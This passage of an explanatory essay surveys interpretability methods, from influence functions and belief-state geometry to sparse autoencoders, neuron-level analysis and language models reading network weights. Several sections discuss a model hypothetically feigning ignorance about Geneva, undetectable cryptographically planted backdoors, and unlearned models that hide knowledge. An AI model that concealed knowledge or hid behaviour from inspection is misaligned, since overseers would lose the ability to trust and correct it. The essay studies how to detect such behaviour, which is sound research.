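Here $\langle \phi \rangle$ is the average of $\phi$ over the sampled weights, $\beta$ is a setting of the sampler, and $\Delta L$ is the loss on code minus the loss on the original data. The covariance on the right is positive when the random nudges that make the model relatively worse at code also tend to raise $\phi$. In that case, training on more code should lower $\phi$. Researchers can calculate this predicted change without retraining the model.

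Baker and colleagues tried the method on a transformer with 3 million weights. It separated the induction heads from the others without any labels for what each head did. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) grouped pieces of text by the responses they produced in a 14-million-weight Pythia model and found 510 groups that people could interpret. About half matched features that a different interpretability method had found. The groups stayed coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion weights.

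Researchers can also run the calculation backwards, choosing a change in the model and working out which change in the data would cause it. *Patterning* (2026) used this method to speed up or delay the formation of an induction circuit in small models. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) then applied it to a reward model with 9 billion weights. Developers use reward models to score a chatbot's answers during training, and many of these models score answers higher for being long or heavily formatted. Wang and colleagues calculated a new weighting for every training example and retrained the model.

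On test cases where the worse answer had the showier style, average accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, about as much as the best published alternative had achieved on another model. On cases where the better answer had the showier style, it fell from 87.6% to 73.6%. Overall accuracy hardly changed. We would expect this pattern if the model relied less on style. The same data weightings reduced the bias in a model with 27 billion weights, without being recalculated. Wang and colleagues traced one side effect, worse performance on some safety questions, to a small class of training examples, and confirmed this by leaving those examples out.

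This is probably the programme's most convincing result, because measurements on one trained model correctly predicted what a change in its training would do. But while a benchmark can measure a bias towards long answers, nobody has a benchmark for hidden beliefs, so it is unclear what one would use the method to change.

### Which examples caused this answer?

Susceptibilities are closely related to influence functions, an older method from statistics. The ideal way to learn how a training example affected a model would be to retrain the model without it, which is far too expensive to do for every example. As *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains, influence functions estimate the effect of giving one example slightly more or less weight. If we remove an example $z$ from a training set of $n$, the loss on a question $q$ changes by approximately

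$$\Delta L(q) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(q)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

Here $\nabla L(q)$ and $\nabla L(z)$ list the slope of each loss with respect to every weight. The matrix $H$ holds the curvature of the training loss, and its inverse accounts for how strongly the rest of the data constrain the weights. Without this middle term, the formula would resemble the neural tangent kernel, with slopes of the loss in place of slopes of the output.

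A network with one weight shows how accurate the method is. Suppose the input is always 1, 99 training examples give the right answer as 2, and one mislabelled example gives it as 5. With a squared-error loss, training sets the weight to the average of these answers, 2.03. Retraining without the bad example would give exactly 2, and the method predicts 2.0003. With only two good examples and one bad one, training sets the weight to 3. Retraining without the bad example would again give 2, but the method predicts 2.33, because it assumes that the change to the data is small, and here a third of the data is removed.

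For a model with a billion weights, $H$ has a billion times a billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues did so for language models with up to 52 billion weights, which makes influence functions the most scalable of the methods discussed here. The accuracy of the approximations is less clear. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimated influence only weakly matched what happened when researchers changed a language model's data. Few people have enough compute to check the estimates. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which studied how models learn grammar, needed about 5,700 GPU hours to validate its attributions by retraining.

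In the Geneva case, we would look for the documents that most influenced the wrong answer. If they were geography pages containing a mistake, the model would probably be mistaken too. If they were stories about people who pretend to be ignorant, we would have some reason to suspect that the model is pretending too. But *Under the Influence* (2026) warns that a document can score highly because it shares some other feature with the question, such as mentioning Switzerland and capitals. Attribution methods can also disagree, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) points out that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever one supports the claim they want to make.

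Even a perfect attribution would only tell us where the answer came from. A model could learn from a mistaken geography page that some people believe Geneva is the capital of Switzerland, and then give that answer to pretend convincingly that it doesn't know the right one.

### What does a good predictor have to believe?

Computational mechanics has the concept closest to "belief". It describes what an ideal observer of a process with hidden states would have to remember in order to predict what comes next.

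Suppose a text switches between a careless guidebook, which names the right capital in 80% of its sentences, and a comic novel, which does so in 20%. After each sentence there is a 10% chance of a switch. The reader can't see which source is speaking and starts out thinking that both are equally likely. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes how to update such a belief in two steps:

$$\bar{q}_t(z) = \sum_{z'} T(z \mid z')\, q_{t-1}(z'), \qquad q_t(z) \propto p(x_t \mid z)\,\bar{q}_t(z)$$

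The reader first allows for a possible switch from the old state $z'$ to the new state $z$, then uses Bayes's rule to adjust the result for the latest observation, $x_t$.

If the first sentence names the right capital, the probability of the guidebook rises from 50% to 80%. Allowing for a switch then lowers it to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. If the next sentence is also right, the new probability is

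$$\frac{0.74 \times 0.8}{0.74 \times 0.8 + 0.26 \times 0.2} \approx 92\%$$

If it is wrong, the probability falls to 42%. These probabilities are the reader's belief state. They contain everything in the text so far that helps predict the next sentence.

With two hidden states, a belief state is a point on a line. With three, it is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. For some processes, the points that an ideal observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, Shai and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on Mess3, a process of this kind with three hidden states. They then looked for the triangle in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to.

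A simple linear map takes these activations to the belief states, and the resulting picture closely resembles the predicted fractal. The network was trained only to predict the next symbol, without being given the hidden states. Because the theory predicted this complicated shape in advance, the match is much stronger evidence for the theory than a pattern found afterwards would be. But the comparison requires knowing the true process, which is possible here because Mess3 is an artificial process with three states. Nobody knows the hidden process behind human writing, so there is no exact prediction to compare a large language model's activations with.

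A belief state also differs in kind from a belief that Geneva is a capital. In the example, the 92% concerns the source of the text. An ideal reader who thought the text came from the comic novel would raise the probability of "Geneva" without taking it to be the capital. To tell which source is more likely, the reader needs to know which capitals are right, or at least which ones guidebooks usually name, but this knowledge is in the rule $p(x_t \mid z)$, which the theory takes as given. So finding the belief state would reveal what kind of text the model predicts, but we might still not know which claims it represents as true. Whether anything in a language model deserves to be called a belief in the ordinary sense is partly a philosophical question.

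Levine also describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that works from behaviour instead of activations. Suppose an agent chooses between two treatments, and a hidden condition determines which one works. We make the condition more and more common and note when the agent changes its choice. If it switches when the condition's frequency reaches 30%, it must consider the treatments equally good at that frequency, so we can infer something about how effective it thinks they are. If the agent chooses nearly perfectly across enough such changes, its choices determine an approximate causal model of its surroundings.

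But the theorem assumes that we know the agent's goal. If we don't, the same behaviour fits many combinations of a goal and a model of the world. The answer "Geneva", for example, could come from a model that has a false belief and wants to be helpful, or from one that has a true belief and wants to look ignorant. The theorem also doesn't show whether or how the agent represents its model of the world internally.

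Levine also mentions work that bears on whether a network's concepts could be untranslatable. John Wentworth and David Lorell have found conditions under which two models that make the same predictions must have internal variables that translate into each other. If people and language models meet these conditions for a concept such as "capital", a translation is guaranteed, but someone would still have to show that they meet them.

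### Can an explanation become a proof?

Compact proofs are a way to check researchers' explanations of a network. A computer program called a verifier takes the network's weights and a proposed explanation, and returns a level of accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a good proof as one with a short calculation and a guarantee close to the true accuracy.

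Suppose a one-weight network should double its input, and its weight is 2.003. If we explain the network as multiplying by 2, with an error of 0.003 in the weight, we can prove in one line that its output is within 0.03 of the right answer for every input between 0 and 10. If we say only that the weight is between 1.9 and 2.1, we can guarantee only that the output is within 1. Testing inputs one at a time requires no understanding of the network, but it quickly becomes impossible. If each number can take 64 values, there are already about 17 million lists of four numbers to test.

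*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tried to prove performance guarantees for small transformers that pick out the largest number in a list. It compared 102 proof strategies on networks from 151 training runs. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations gave better guarantees. But the transformers had a single attention-only layer, and the proofs produced no qualitatively new insights into them.

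The main obstacle was the accumulation of small errors with no apparent structure. Suppose an explanation ignores 100 small effects, each of which can shift the output by 0.01 in either direction. A proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they all point the same way and add up to 1. If their directions are unrelated, the typical total is only about 0.1. A large network has so many of these effects that the guarantee becomes worthless, even if the explanation is excellent.

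The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment theory, wants to replace the proof with a heuristic estimate, which treats quantities as independent unless someone points out a connection between them. Suppose a model does something dangerous only if two internal conditions hold, and each holds for one input in 10,000. The heuristic estimate would start at one in 100 million, which is too rare to find by testing a few million inputs. If someone then notices that both conditions respond to the same word, the estimate rises. The estimate can be wrong, but it should improve as people supply more information about the network's structure.

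This only works if surprising behaviour has an identifiable structure. ARC's no-coincidence conjecture is roughly that if a computation has a property that would be an outrageous coincidence in a random computation, then the property has a short explanation that a computer can check quickly.

The precise version of the conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which are simple computations that can be run backwards. Take a circuit with 30 input bits and 30 output bits. About a million inputs end in ten zeros, and in a random circuit we expect roughly one in a thousand of these, or about a thousand in total, to produce an output that also ends in ten zeros. A circuit with no such cases would be an extremely unlikely coincidence unless something in its design prevented them. According to the conjecture, there is a single efficient checking procedure that accepts at least one short explanation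 for each circuit with no such cases, but accepts no explanation for 99% of random circuits.

Nobody has proved the conjecture. If it is true, and if something similar holds for neural networks, then anything a trained network does far better than chance has an explanation in its weights. That would encourage anyone who worries that the weights are essentially opaque, meaning that no one could ever understand them. But the conjecture is only that the explanation exists, and finding it might take longer than the age of the universe.

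Cryptography gives a reason to distinguish between whether an explanation exists and whether anyone can find it. Under standard assumptions about which problems are hard for computers, someone who controls the training of certain kinds of network can plant a behaviour that nobody can feasibly find by inspecting the weights. The person who planted it has a short explanation of the behaviour, in the form of a secret key, but nobody else can feasibly work it out.

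So no practical method of inspection can catch every planted behaviour in every network, however good our theories become. If an untrusted supplier provides the weights, a clean inspection cannot prove that the model is safe. But the known constructions require a person to deliberately use cryptography to conceal something, and there is no obvious reason gradient descent would produce one, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training hides things this way. If a model learned from its training data to feign ignorance about Geneva, the mechanism might be messy and hard to find, but it probably wouldn't be cryptographically hidden. That assumption would be less safe if a capable and untrustworthy AI had helped to train the model.

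## Can people read a network's neurons and circuits?

Even if every surprising behaviour has an explanation in a network's weights, somebody still has to find it. Most interpretability researchers try to do this by dividing a trained network into parts that people can describe, then testing whether those descriptions are accurate.

Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI set out this method in *Zoom In* (2020), using InceptionV1, a network Google had trained to recognise what is in a photograph. They looked for features, meaning properties of the input that the network represents, such as a curve at a certain angle or a car wheel. They then traced how features combine into circuits, groups of connected parts that carry out an identifiable computation. One circuit detects cars from windows near the top and wheels near the bottom.

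A network's neurons are easiest to read if each one stands for one feature. Many neurons in InceptionV1 seemed to, but one responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic because it appears to have several unrelated meanings. Language models seemed harder to read. In one small model, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

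### Three features in two neurons

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. Suppose a network has to record three features, A, B and C, with only two neurons. The activations of the two neurons are a point on a plane, so each feature can have its own direction on that plane, 120 degrees from the others:

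$$A = (1,\ 0), \qquad B = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad C = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

A later neuron reads a feature by multiplying the two activations by that feature's coordinates and adding the products. If only A is present, the activations are (1, 0). The reading is then 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, because the features are 120 degrees apart and the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5. ReLU turns the negative readings into zero, so the network recovers all three values exactly.

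Features interfere with each other when they occur together. If A and B are both present, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and each feature reads 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are present, the directions cancel out and every feature reads 0.

So superposition helps when features are rare. If each feature is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more coincide in about 3 inputs out of 10,000. A network that gave A and B a neuron each and ignored C would be wrong in 100 out of 10,000. By squared error, overlapping is better as long as each feature is present in less than about 46% of inputs.

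This makes the neurons hard to read. The first neuron responds to all three features, and the second is positive for B and negative for C. Larger networks can represent many more features this way, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons. But a network can also confuse features that share neurons. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a 2023 introduction for general readers, describes two neurons that hold five concepts, where "dog" and "heart" together might look like "apple".

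### A network that people understand

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out almost completely how one small transformer does modular addition, or clock arithmetic, the task whose Fourier features theorists later explained. On a clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is a hand at 270 degrees and 5 is a hand at 150 degrees. The network represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle. To add the numbers it has to add the angles, which it does with two identities from school trigonometry:

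$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha + \beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

For 9 and 5 these give 0.5 and 0.87, which describe a hand at 60 degrees, or two o'clock. The network then scores every possible answer by how closely that answer's hand lines up with this one.

The real network works with 113 numbers instead of 12. A step of one is only about 3 degrees, so on a single clock the right answer would score only slightly higher than its neighbours. The network therefore uses five clocks whose hands turn at different speeds, and only the right answer lines up on all of them. On a clock that turns 14 times as fast, for example, the numbers just above and below the right answer are about 45 degrees away from it.

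When Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation, removing any of the five frequencies from the network made its answers worse, while removing all the others together made them better. The formula accounted for about 95% of the variation in the network's scores.

This is about as complete as any explanation of a trained network so far, but the researchers had unusual advantages. The network had a single layer, they knew exactly what task it was doing, and they could check all 12,769 possible sums. The explanation also does not apply to every network that learns the task. In the same year, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that networks with a slightly different design could learn it by another method, which they named the Pizza algorithm.

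### Dictionaries, traced circuits and sparse networks

Nobody can write down the task of a language model in this way, so researchers needed a method that finds features without knowing them in advance. If superposition is the problem, one solution is to undo it. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a long list of directions, often called a dictionary, and rewrites each set of activations $x$ as a sum of a few of them. Training makes this quantity small:

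$$\Big\lVert x - \sum_i f_i d_i \Big\rVert^2 + \gamma \sum_i |f_i|$$

Here $d_i$ is a direction in the dictionary and $f_i$ is how strongly it is present. The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second pushes most of the $f_i$ to zero, and $\gamma$ sets its strength. In the toy example, a good dictionary would list the three directions A, B and C, each of which has one meaning.

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic used this method to turn the 512 neurons of a one-layer language model into about 4,000 features, most of which people could interpret. When they replaced the neurons' activations with reconstructions from these features, the model kept 79% of the benefit that the neurons bring to its predictions. The next year they extracted sets of up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, including a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Each set accounted for at least 65% of the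 variance in the activations at one point in the middle of the model.

Such percentages can make the remaining errors look smaller than they are. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best dictionaries of the time usually made a language model predict as badly as one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing. He noted that a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, because the last improvements take the most computing. A dictionary might miss half the features and still raise the loss by only a small fraction of a nat. It's also easy to find features that look meaningful, since dictionaries produce some even for transformers with random weights, which haven't learned anything.

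A dictionary lists features but doesn't show how the model uses them. In 2025, Anthropic researchers used circuit tracing to study this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced the model's neurons with dictionary features, which influence one another more simply, and graphed those influences for a single prompt. When the prompt asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

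A graph like this for the Geneva question could show whether the model retrieves "Bern" on the way to its answer, but each graph explains only one answer to one prompt. The method gave the Anthropic team satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The simplified network also predicted the same next word as the real model only about half the time, so the graphs need a correction for its errors.

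In 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to avoid the tangle instead of undoing it, by training small transformers in which nearly every weight had to be zero. Each neuron therefore had only a few connections. They then looked for the smallest part of a model that could still do a given task. One task was to end a piece of text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that began it. The model had one neuron that detected quotation marks and another that distinguished single from double ones, and an attention head copied this information to the end of the text. Across 20 simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that did equally well.

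These circuits are clear enough to check connection by connection. But they explain the models' behavior on only 20 tasks, which the researchers chose. The method also takes a lot of computing, which makes sparsity unattractive to developers, and it can't be applied to a model already trained in the ordinary way.

### Were the neurons readable all along?

Nick Cammarata, who helped make the cat-and-car neuron famous, now thinks the field misread it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), an essay he calls a working hypothesis, he argues that a network's own neurons are mostly readable and that researchers can study them directly. By then he worked at Goodfire, an interpretability start-up.

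Cammarata looked again at the images that activate the neuron to find what they have in common, and concluded that it detects a V shape, which occurs in both a cat's face and the front of a car. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that V-shaped flames and foxes' faces also activate the neuron, while rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that pool tables activate it but a dobermann's face and a snail's shell do not.

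People can find something in common between almost any two things, so a clever label is weak evidence by itself. This label is better because it also fits flames and pool tables, which are unrelated to cats or cars. Cammarata says InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons that detect a pose or shape shared by different kinds of object.

Cammarata also withdraws his interpretation of the circuit that introduced superposition to the field. In 2019, he and Olah saw a car feature spread into several dog neurons and concluded that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. He now says that no later neuron uses that combination. It was the only such circuit he ever saw, and he knows of no other published example.

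His strongest evidence comes from retraining the network. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were interpretable, which he blames on flaws in its design. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, he judges 99–100% of them easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. A small network might have one neuron for cars in general, while a larger one had separate neurons for particular kinds of car. If networks used superposition because they were short of neurons, the smaller ones should instead have combined more unrelated things in the same neuron.

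That tests the two explanations, but only for one kind of network. InceptionV1 sorts photographs into about 1,000 categories, while a language model has to handle far more concepts. The earlier research also gives some reason for caution. Other researchers applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of InceptionV1 and found curve detectors that were missing from the individual neurons. They could also split some polysemantic neurons into simpler features.

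Cammarata attributes most of the neurons that still look polysemantic to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron branches into related meanings during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined unrelated things. In a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata describes a neuron that responded to "pr", to seemingly random characters in web addresses, and to some Bengali. When he decoded the addresses, he found that they contained words with "pr" too.

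Knowing one meaning of a neuron helps us work out its others if those meanings developed from one another, but not if the network packed unrelated features together merely because they rarely occur at the same time.

### How many neurons have one meaning?

In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL, or roughly 5,200 out of 307,200. Hindustan Times reports that he now believes about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. For Qwen3-32B, a much newer model, his preliminary estimates are that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% have a role that nobody yet understands.

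The sample of 500 is large enough, since chance would shift the result by only about four percentage points either way. It is less clear whether the 1.7% and 90% figures measure the same thing. In 2023, the OpenAI team asked GPT-4 to explain each neuron, then measured how well the explanation predicted the neuron's activation on each word. A neuron can have one main meaning and still fail that test if the explanation doesn't predict how strongly the neuron will respond. For this reason, thezvi denies that the two figures are comparable, though he considers the essay good and important.

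The 90% is also a share of neuron poles, not whole neurons. In many current language models, a neuron computes two weighted sums, passes one through a function similar to ReLU, and multiplies the results. Its activation can therefore be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata counts the two signs, or poles, separately. By this measure, three of the four poles in the toy example have exactly one meaning, even though that network was built to be in superposition. Only the negative pole of the first neuron responds to two features. The 90% is still informative, because a network that packed dozens of unrelated features into each neuron would score far lower.

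Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, raised a similar complaint. IBTimes UK reports that he found the work interesting but thought its definition of a neuron with a single meaning was too loose, and that several of its examples still looked polysemantic to him. He called it "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Cammarata admits that the percentage depends on where one draws the line. Including weak activations, for example, gives a neuron for the *Titanic* extra meanings such as steam engines and other voyages. He argues that why things share a neuron matters more than any single score. That is reasonable, but the 90% is still hard to test, because two careful people could count the same neuron differently.

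A technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed in November. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model divided into experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those experts raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than the rest. The team, which includes Cammarata, grants that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

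They also tested whether descriptions of neurons predict anything, which partly answers the complaint about loose definitions. Using only descriptions written by AI agents, another model could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That is a fairly easy test, since a neuron for Colorado has little to do with most random text. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The descriptions could also be used to write new passages that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

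A 2.9% rise in loss is larger than it sounds, and Bushnaq's warning applies here too. If loss falls with size according to a power law with an exponent of 0.1, we would expect the same rise from making the network a quarter smaller. For a model with a loss of 2 nats, the rise is 0.058 nats, over 100,000 times what one rare false answer about Geneva would add. Something important could therefore still depend on the weak activations.

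All these results on weak activations came from one model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models of different sizes must keep to stay within the same 2.9%. Larger models need to keep more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. From the smallest to the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, the number for each token rises from about 14,000 to 286,000, while the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%. The 92.2% figure for Goodfire's model also leaves out one expert that is always active. With that expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 8%.

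This independent test supports the claim that a minority of neurons accounts for most of the computation on any token, but anyone who wants to follow every step would have more to read in a bigger model. The test doesn't measure how many neurons have a single meaning. inneratom-ai has promised a study of that, and until it or something similar appears, the 90% figure rests on the judgement of Cammarata and his colleagues.

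*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a project for Anthropic's fellowship programme, comes closest to independent support. Shone and Dunlap looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 responds to two seemingly unrelated kinds of question, about a password-cracking program and about the author of a Gospel. It adds the word "John", which fits both because the program is named John the Ripper. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. But a neuron that adds one concept at a time could still add different concepts on different occasions, so the 1% doesn't confirm Cammarata's 90%.

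### What do the neurons compute together?

Nanda's other objection would apply even if every neuron had exactly one meaning. According to Hindustan Times, he worries that people could understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. For example, a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active alongside a neuron for socks.

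Five neurons that can each be on or off have 32 possible combinations, so there are about 4.3 billion possible rules for which combinations trigger a behaviour. We can't tell from the five neurons' labels which rule the network follows, so we have to work it out from the weights that connect them to later neurons. That is easy for five neurons, but GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, not counting larger groups.

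In clock arithmetic, someone who had labelled every input feature of a network perfectly would still not know whether the network adds or subtracts. It needs the same cosines and sines of the two numbers to subtract 5 from 9 as to add 5 to 9. The trigonometric identities for the two operations differ only in the sign of their second terms.

Cammarata expects the connections to become easier to understand as researchers label more neurons, because each explanation limits what the neighbouring ones can be, as in a crossword. He thinks understanding a whole network may be easier than searching it for one vague concept such as deception, which probably has many parts that nobody has named. He says the idea that this might be most of what we need is highly speculative. The crossword comparison is plausible, but a wrong label would also mislead people about the neighbouring neurons.

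Other researchers have been less impressed. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be right, since people might be able to describe most of a model's neurons and still understand very little of what they compute together. Yudkowsky replied with a parable and did not accept the essay's conclusions, according to IBTimes UK, though thezvi's impression was that he had become slightly less pessimistic.

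If Cammarata is right, networks are less opaque in the mechanism sense than most researchers believed, because their parts have meanings that people can discover. The result would also weaken Yudkowsky's older guess that what lies behind the matrices is too alien to translate. If people can describe all but a few percent of a model's neurons, those neurons aren't alien, although what the model computes with them still could be. Recursive generalization might also make networks less opaque in the theory sense, since it is a claim about how training forms features, but so far it is a pattern that one team has observed and not a general account.

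Weights may still be opaque in the belief sense even when individual neurons are readable. A neuron that responds to "Bern" shows that the model can represent Bern, but not that it takes Bern to be the Swiss capital. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. We might therefore find readable neurons for Switzerland, capitals and Bern, and still have to work out how they interact when the model answers "Geneva".

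An experiment in Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) comes close to this case. They examined models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous facts about hacking. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and individual neurons helped show how. These models were playing dumb in roughly the sense the LessWrong commenter had in mind, though because of deliberate training rather than any plan of their own. But Shone and Dunlap could compare each neuron with the same neuron in the model before it was trained to forget. If a model had learned to hide its knowledge during its original training, there might be no version without the concealment to compare it with.

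## Can AI systems read weights directly?

People can't examine every neuron in a large model, so researchers already use AI systems to label many of them. In November 2026, four researchers at MIT reported a more direct approach. They pasted all of a small network's weights into a prompt, and a general-purpose language model identified the game the network played.

Specialised tools for this already existed. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews a field that treats trained weights as data for other programs to analyse or generate. The MIT team used an ordinary commercial model instead.

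### What did GPT-6 Astra read and change?

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship language model, networks that play simplified arcade games on a 10 × 10 grid. Astra received each network's 17,253 weights as text and had no tools. It identified Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks, with 99% confidence, and also recognised Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway. In other tests, it named the shapes that small diffusion models draw.

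Astra also edited the weights of a network that had learned to drive a car but could never get it over a red strip. After Astra changed 3.5% of the weights, the car backed up and jumped the strip.

The result that attracted the most attention involved Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model with 0.8 billion weights. Astra edited 0.016% of them, and the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The model was known to repeat itself until it reached the length limit. Astra traced this repetition to a direction that neurons in layers 15 and 19 kept adding to the activations, and changed 131,072 weights to weaken it, according to a Chinese press report, IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*. In the maths tests, the share of answers that reached the limit fell from 93% to 33.1%.

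So the edit mostly let Qwen finish answers it could already work out. Astra had much less success with Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops. Gemma's MATH-500 score rose only from 6.8% to 7.7%. Astra did more than read Qwen's weights, since it had Python and could run the model on practice problems in up to 50 rounds. The Russian business site Инк reports that the successful session took about 20 hours.

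A less publicised test is more relevant to safety. Astra had to identify which of two language models was sycophantic, meaning prone to tell users what they want to hear. Ahmed (2026) notes in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* that Astra could not tell from the weights alone. It succeeded when it could inspect the models' attention patterns, which depend on the input.

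### How much of this is reading?

Matthew Honnibal, who wrote the language-processing library spaCy, called the MIT post misleading because it combines very different kinds of access. According to *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), he objected that only three of the experiments used raw weights alone, while every experiment on a language model used Python. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, agrees that the two kinds should be treated separately. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, adds that some of the results rest on thousands of trials and others on three or four correct answers, though he credits the team with releasing complete logs.

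Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, thinks a smart human researcher could have done all of it, and he shows how for the game networks. The prompt told Astra what each input meant. Each of the 100 squares has five inputs, with labels such as "agent" and "moving objects", and each input has a weight to each of 32 neurons. So 16,000 weights, or 93% of the network, start from a labelled square. Goedecke used three lines of Python to measure how large the 32 weights from each input are, and coloured the squares accordingly. The paddle in Breakout appears as a line along the bottom, and the maze is visible in Pac-Man.

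Gradient descent produces this picture because the slope of the loss with respect to a first-layer weight is proportional to the input that the weight multiplies. If the paddle never enters a square, the input for that square is always 0, so the slope is also 0 and the weight stays near its small starting value. The first layer therefore records where things appeared during training.

Goworek and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute repeated the test in a three-day project. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's leading public model at the time, each named the game in 12 of 12 attempts. Both did no better than chance when the team shuffled the numbers within each matrix, so they were not just guessing from the prompt. Qwen3.8-27B, a model small enough for Willison to run on his laptop, was right in 50 of 132 attempts, compared with 17 of 116 on shuffled weights.

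The team then trained networks on three new games. In their version of Whac-A-Mole, the agent walks to one of nine holes and hits the mole by choosing to do nothing. Astra found all nine holes and named the game every time, but wrongly described the agent as collecting moles by stepping on them. An earlier network with less training used only six holes, and Astra found exactly those six. In another game, an asteroid falls towards a spaceship and dodges its bullets. Astra described the layout almost exactly but missed that the ship fires the bullets, and it called the game Frogger. It did better in one of three runs on a shooting game, where it inferred that "up" and "down" fire shots from the fact that the agent never leaves its row.

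Astra therefore got real information from the weights, but it was mainly the layout of the board, which people can also see in a heatmap. It was much worse at working out what the network's actions do.

### Does the reader fill in what it expects?

Ahmed tested whether Opus 5.5 reads weights or recognises a familiar kind of network and guesses the rest. The test used image classifiers with about 125,000 weights. Opus received every weight as text, but no tools, class names or dataset name.

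Some of the networks were trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. In the usual order, outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 are vehicles and the other six are animals. Opus found these two groups in the last layer's weights and named the dataset. Ahmed then renumbered the outputs so that the vehicles were 2, 4, 5 and 7. Opus found the new group of four, which it could only have learned from the weights. But it still assigned the class names in the standard order, so it labeled the automobile and truck outputs as deer and horse. It interpreted nine pairs of classes and got all of them wrong.

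Another network, which classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy, had a feature that fired most on trees and favoured output 4, the label for trees. Opus described the feature as dark green and concluded that output 4 meant "frog". It gave 70% confidence that the network had learned from photographs of animals.

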